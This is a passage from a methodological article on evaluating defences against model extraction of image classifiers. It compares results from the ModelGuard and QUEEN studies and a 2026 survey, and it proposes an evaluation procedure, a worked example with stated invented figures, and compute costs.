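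Rounding again causes much of the disagreement on the harder datasets. Among the six shared defences, it ranks second on CUB200 in the ModelGuard study and last in the QUEEN study. Leaving it out raises the agreement on each of the three harder datasets to 0.40. The QUEEN study's CUB200 figures are also doubtful for the reasons given earlier, so the agreement of 0.07 may partly reflect a mistake or an unreported difference in set-up.

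The division of the defences into a stronger and a weaker group does carry over. In both studies and on all four datasets, label-only output and ModelGuard-W protected better than the reverse sigmoid, Adaptive Misinformation and MAD. The gap between the two groups was only 0.42 and 0.67 points on CIFAR-10, but at least 1.95 points in the other six comparisons. This grouping is somewhat reliable, but the order within each group is much less so.

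### A published comparison with one target

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, the 2026 survey, contains a table that many readers may use to choose a defence. It lists the accuracy of the copies that 12 attacks made of a CIFAR-10 classifier, with no defence and with each of eight defences. The survey does not rank the defences, but readers can do so by comparing the accuracy of the best copy made against each one. By this measure, where lower is better, QUEEN comes first with 84.24%, followed by ModelGuard-S with 85.36%.

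The survey's figures for QUEEN match those in the QUEEN paper, and all its other figures match those in the ModelGuard paper, although the survey describes this as a unified set-up that allows "a fair comparison". QUEEN's lead of 1.12 points therefore comes from comparing copies of two different targets, and the QUEEN target was 0.96 points less accurate to begin with. The best copy reached 90.8% of its target's accuracy under QUEEN and 91.1% under ModelGuard-S, so most of the lead disappears when accuracy is measured relative to the target.

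The attacks also differ. In the survey's row for the smoothing attack, the copy has 87.86% accuracy without a defence and 10.00% with QUEEN, an apparent reduction of almost 78 points. The 87.86% comes from Tang and colleagues. When Chen and colleagues ran their own version of the attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 target, the copy reached only 65.43%. About 22 of the 78 points therefore come from a difference between the two studies, not from QUEEN.

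The table also leaves out how much accuracy honest customers lose under each defence. Both original papers report the target model's accuracy under each defence. QUEEN lowered it by 2.73 points on CIFAR-10, while ModelGuard-S left it unchanged.

A reader may safely infer that results against unprepared attackers are weak evidence of protection, and that none of these defences achieved much on this CIFAR-10 target. Several columns contain very low figures, but at least one attack on each defence produced a copy with more than 84% accuracy. The table gives no good grounds for choosing QUEEN over ModelGuard-S, or for expecting the small effects to stay small on a model with 200 classes.

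The survey does include an extraction experiment on other data, the PathMNIST tissue images, but without any defence. Its text and table give different accuracies for the copies: 37.06% versus 34.69% with probabilities, and 40.15% versus 36.32% with labels. Both differences are larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the seven ModelGuard results on CIFAR-10. The survey calls for shared benchmarks and standard reporting of query budgets, access and the costs of defences, which would make such tables more useful.

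### Three claims that need different evidence

A paper may claim that its defence works at all, that it has an effect of a certain size, or that it outperforms other defences. Datasets that provide good evidence for one of these claims can be inadequate for another.

One dataset may be enough to show that a defence can work, provided that it leaves room for defence (the gap between the best copies made with probabilities and with labels alone) and that the copy does worse even under the strongest attack designed with the defence in mind. Showing that the defence works in general requires success on several varied targets, and one clear failure refutes the claim. Adaptive Misinformation fails on CUB200, where the best attack did slightly better against the defended target than against the undefended one. A failure on CIFAR-10 alone would mean less for a label-preserving defence, because even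 a perfect one could have lowered the copy's score by only 1.70 points there.

The size of an effect depends on the combination of target, queries and attacks. ModelGuard-S lowered the best copy's accuracy by 2.50 points on CIFAR-10 and 15.72 on CUB200, and neither figure can be used to predict the other. Dividing by the room for defence makes results easier to compare, but they still vary. The table shows the results of this division for two defences in both studies.

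| Share of the room for defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | CUB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse sigmoid, Tang and colleagues | 75% | 11% | 3% | 0% |
| Reverse sigmoid, Chen and colleagues | 69% | 22% | 24% | 12% |
| Rounding, Tang and colleagues | 29% | 24% | 17% | 28% |
| Rounding, Chen and colleagues | −1% | 11% | 15% | 11% |

The reverse sigmoid seems to achieve around 70% of what a label-preserving defence could on CIFAR-10, but less than a quarter on each of the other datasets. A paper that tested it only on CIFAR-10 would have greatly overstated its value, even if it reported the share correctly. The CIFAR-10 shares are also imprecise, because an error of 0.3 points changes them by 18 percentage points. On CUB200, using the room that Tang and colleagues measured, the same error changes the share by less than two percentage points. To claim a typical effect, a paper needs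 results from several datasets and should give the full range as well as any average.

A claim that one defence beats its rivals needs the most evidence, because the differences between defences are often smaller than the effects of the defences themselves. Every defence must be tested against the same attacks on the same target models, and must degrade the service for honest customers by a similar amount. The advantage should exceed the variation between runs and appear on most of the datasets. If two defences are equally good, the chance that one of them still comes out ahead on all four datasets is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%.

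The choice of defence used for comparison can also decide the outcome. Chen and colleagues compared QUEEN with ModelGuard-W and left out ModelGuard-S, reasoning that ModelGuard-W is better in most cases. ModelGuard-W is better against attackers who train directly on the answers, but ModelGuard-S kept the copy's accuracy lower against the strongest attack on all four datasets in the original study. A claim to beat ModelGuard should therefore be based on a comparison with ModelGuard-S.

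### A sound evaluation

Oliynyk and colleagues give the most detailed recommendations for extraction experiments, but they wrote them for attacks and note that researchers still need to develop general guidelines for testing defences. The procedure below applies their advice to defences and adds a label-only baseline, repeated runs and the share of the room for defence.

1. Define the attacker first. State what data, outputs and pretrained networks the attacker has, whether the attacker knows the target's architecture, and how many queries are allowed. Count any images that the attacker has the target label for validation.
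2. Choose targets that differ in class count and difficulty. Keep at least one familiar dataset, so that readers can compare the results with earlier work.
3. Check whether the query images overlap with the target's training or test images, and report how much. Remove duplicates of test images, but leave the standard test set itself unchanged.
4. Fix the defence's settings by a rule before looking at any copy's accuracy on the test set.
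5. Attack the undefended target, a label-only service and the defended target. Use attacks designed for the defence, and run every label-only attack against the defended target too.
6. Repeat the whole experiment with newly trained targets, new draws of query images and new starting weights for the copies. Report the spread.
7. For each dataset, give the target's accuracy with and without the defence, the copy's accuracy and fidelity, and the share of the room that the defence used. Include the datasets on which it failed.

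For the second step, the variety of datasets matters more than their number. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025) reviews defences against backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model) and finds the same reliance on CIFAR-10. It warns that researchers may tune defences too closely to a few simple datasets, and advises them to vary the complexity of the datasets instead of just adding more.

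The fourth step needs a rule because the same setting can have different effects on different datasets, as it did for the reverse sigmoid. For Adaptive Misinformation, Tang and colleagues required only that the target's accuracy not fall significantly. It fell by 0.81 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.51 on Caltech256. The same defence lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.59 points in the QUEEN study and by 1.28 in the ModelGuard study, so the two groups were in effect testing different versions of it. A limit of, say, one point of lost accuracy on held-out training images would remove the freedom to choose how much accuracy the defence may lose.

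Researchers who try ten strengths of a defence on each test set and report the best one will find some improvement by luck, most easily where the real differences are small. They can avoid this by tuning the defence on one development dataset and applying the resulting rule for setting its strength unchanged to the others.

### A worked example

Suppose a group tests a new label-preserving defence on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB200, with five complete runs on each. The figures in this example are invented, but the room for defence is close to that in the ModelGuard experiments.

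On CIFAR-100, the defence lowers the best copy's accuracy by 2.6, 3.3, 2.9, 3.5 and 2.7 points in the five runs. The mean reduction is 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 0.39 and a standard error of 0.17 (0.39/√5). For five runs, the 95% range extends 2.78 standard errors, or about 0.5 points, on either side of the mean, which gives 2.5 to 3.5 points. The defence therefore uses 60% of the 5.0 points of room, with a range of 50 to 70%.

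If the spread between runs is the same on the other two datasets, the results might look like this:

| Target dataset | Room for defence | Reduction | Share of the room | Best rival's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.7 points | 0.6 ± 0.5 points | 35% (6–65%) | 0.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.0 points | 3.0 ± 0.5 points | 60% (50–70%) | 2.0 points |
| CUB200 | 18.0 points | 5.4 ± 0.5 points | 30% (27–33%) | 7.2 points |

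The ranges don't account for error in the room. A real evaluation has such error, so the group should calculate the share separately for each run.

The group can claim that the defence works on CIFAR-100 and CUB200, and probably on CIFAR-10. It can't give one figure for the size of the effect, because the largest reduction in points is also the smallest share of the room for reduction. If the differences between the two defences were measured about as precisely as the reductions, the new defence is better than the rival on CIFAR-100 and worse on CUB200, and the CIFAR-10 result is too close to call. The group can't claim that its defence beats the rival in general, although it would have reported a clear success if it had tested only on CIFAR-100.

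The copy would still be less accurate on all three targets if the service returned only labels. The group would therefore also have to show that its altered probabilities help honest customers, for example in recognising uncertain predictions.

### What this costs a small group

The ModelGuard comparison ran on a server with one graphics card. Each dataset has 96 results in the tables (12 attacks on each of eight conditions, including the undefended target). Many of these must be identical, such as the results of the label-only attack on every defence that keeps the top class. For the distinct results alone, Tang and colleagues had to train about 76 copies per dataset, or roughly 300 in all, without repeating any.

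A small group can get better evidence from about the same number of copies by testing fewer defences. Suppose it tests three targets under four conditions: no defence, labels only, the new defence and the best rival. A first pass with seven attacks takes 3 × 4 × 7 = 84 copies. The group then repeats the three strongest attacks for each condition in five new runs, which takes another 3 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 180 copies, for a total of 264. It reports only the new runs, because an attack's lead in a single pass may be partly due to chance.

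Most of the computing time goes to the copies trained on full-sized photographs. Training one copy on 50,000 answers for 30 epochs means processing 1.5 million images. If the card handles 250 full-sized photographs a second, a CUB200 copy takes about 1.7 hours, and 88 of them take six days. If it handles 5,000 small images a second, a CIFAR copy takes five minutes, and the other 176 copies take about 15 hours. The whole plan would take around a week on one card, plus the time to prepare the adaptive attacks. New targets would add little, since a CUB200 target, with about 6,000 training images and 100 epochs, takes less than half as long to train as a single copy.

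Some defences slow the target's responses. In timings by Chen and colleagues on CIFAR-10, an undefended target answered 1,000 queries in 1.28 seconds, while one defended with MAD took 30.76 seconds. At those rates, 50,000 queries would take about one minute without the defence and 26 minutes with it.

CIFAR-10 is cheap per run, but it is an expensive place to compare defences with similar results. The number of runs needed to detect a difference δ is roughly

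n ≈ 7.85 · (s / δ)²

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between runs, and the constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With s at 0.39 points, as in the example, separating two defences that are 0.34 points apart takes at least ten runs. On CUB200, neighbouring defences in the ModelGuard ranking are about three points apart on average. A difference of that size would be visible in almost any single run, and a few repeats would be enough to confirm that the noise really is small.

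Data-free attacks can use far more queries than the 50,000 per copy in this plan. Cheng and colleagues allowed 10 million, or 200 times as many, for a data-free attack on CIFAR-100 that uses only labels. A small group can leave such attacks out on the harder targets if it limits its claims to attackers with real images. Side experiments can also stay on one dataset that needs little compute. Cheng and colleagues tested combinations of architectures only on CIFAR-10, which is reasonable as long as the main result doesn't depend on those tests.

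The common test bed further reduces the work of evaluation. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025), a paper on watermarking, uses the same four target datasets, query pools and target networks as the ModelGuard and QUEEN studies. If groups released their trained target models and the outputs, others could skip part of the work and compare defences on identical models. They would still need to train some new targets, since a defence might happen to suit the released ones. A group that can test on only two datasets should choose CIFAR-100 and CUB200 over CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and use its remaining resources for repeated runs.
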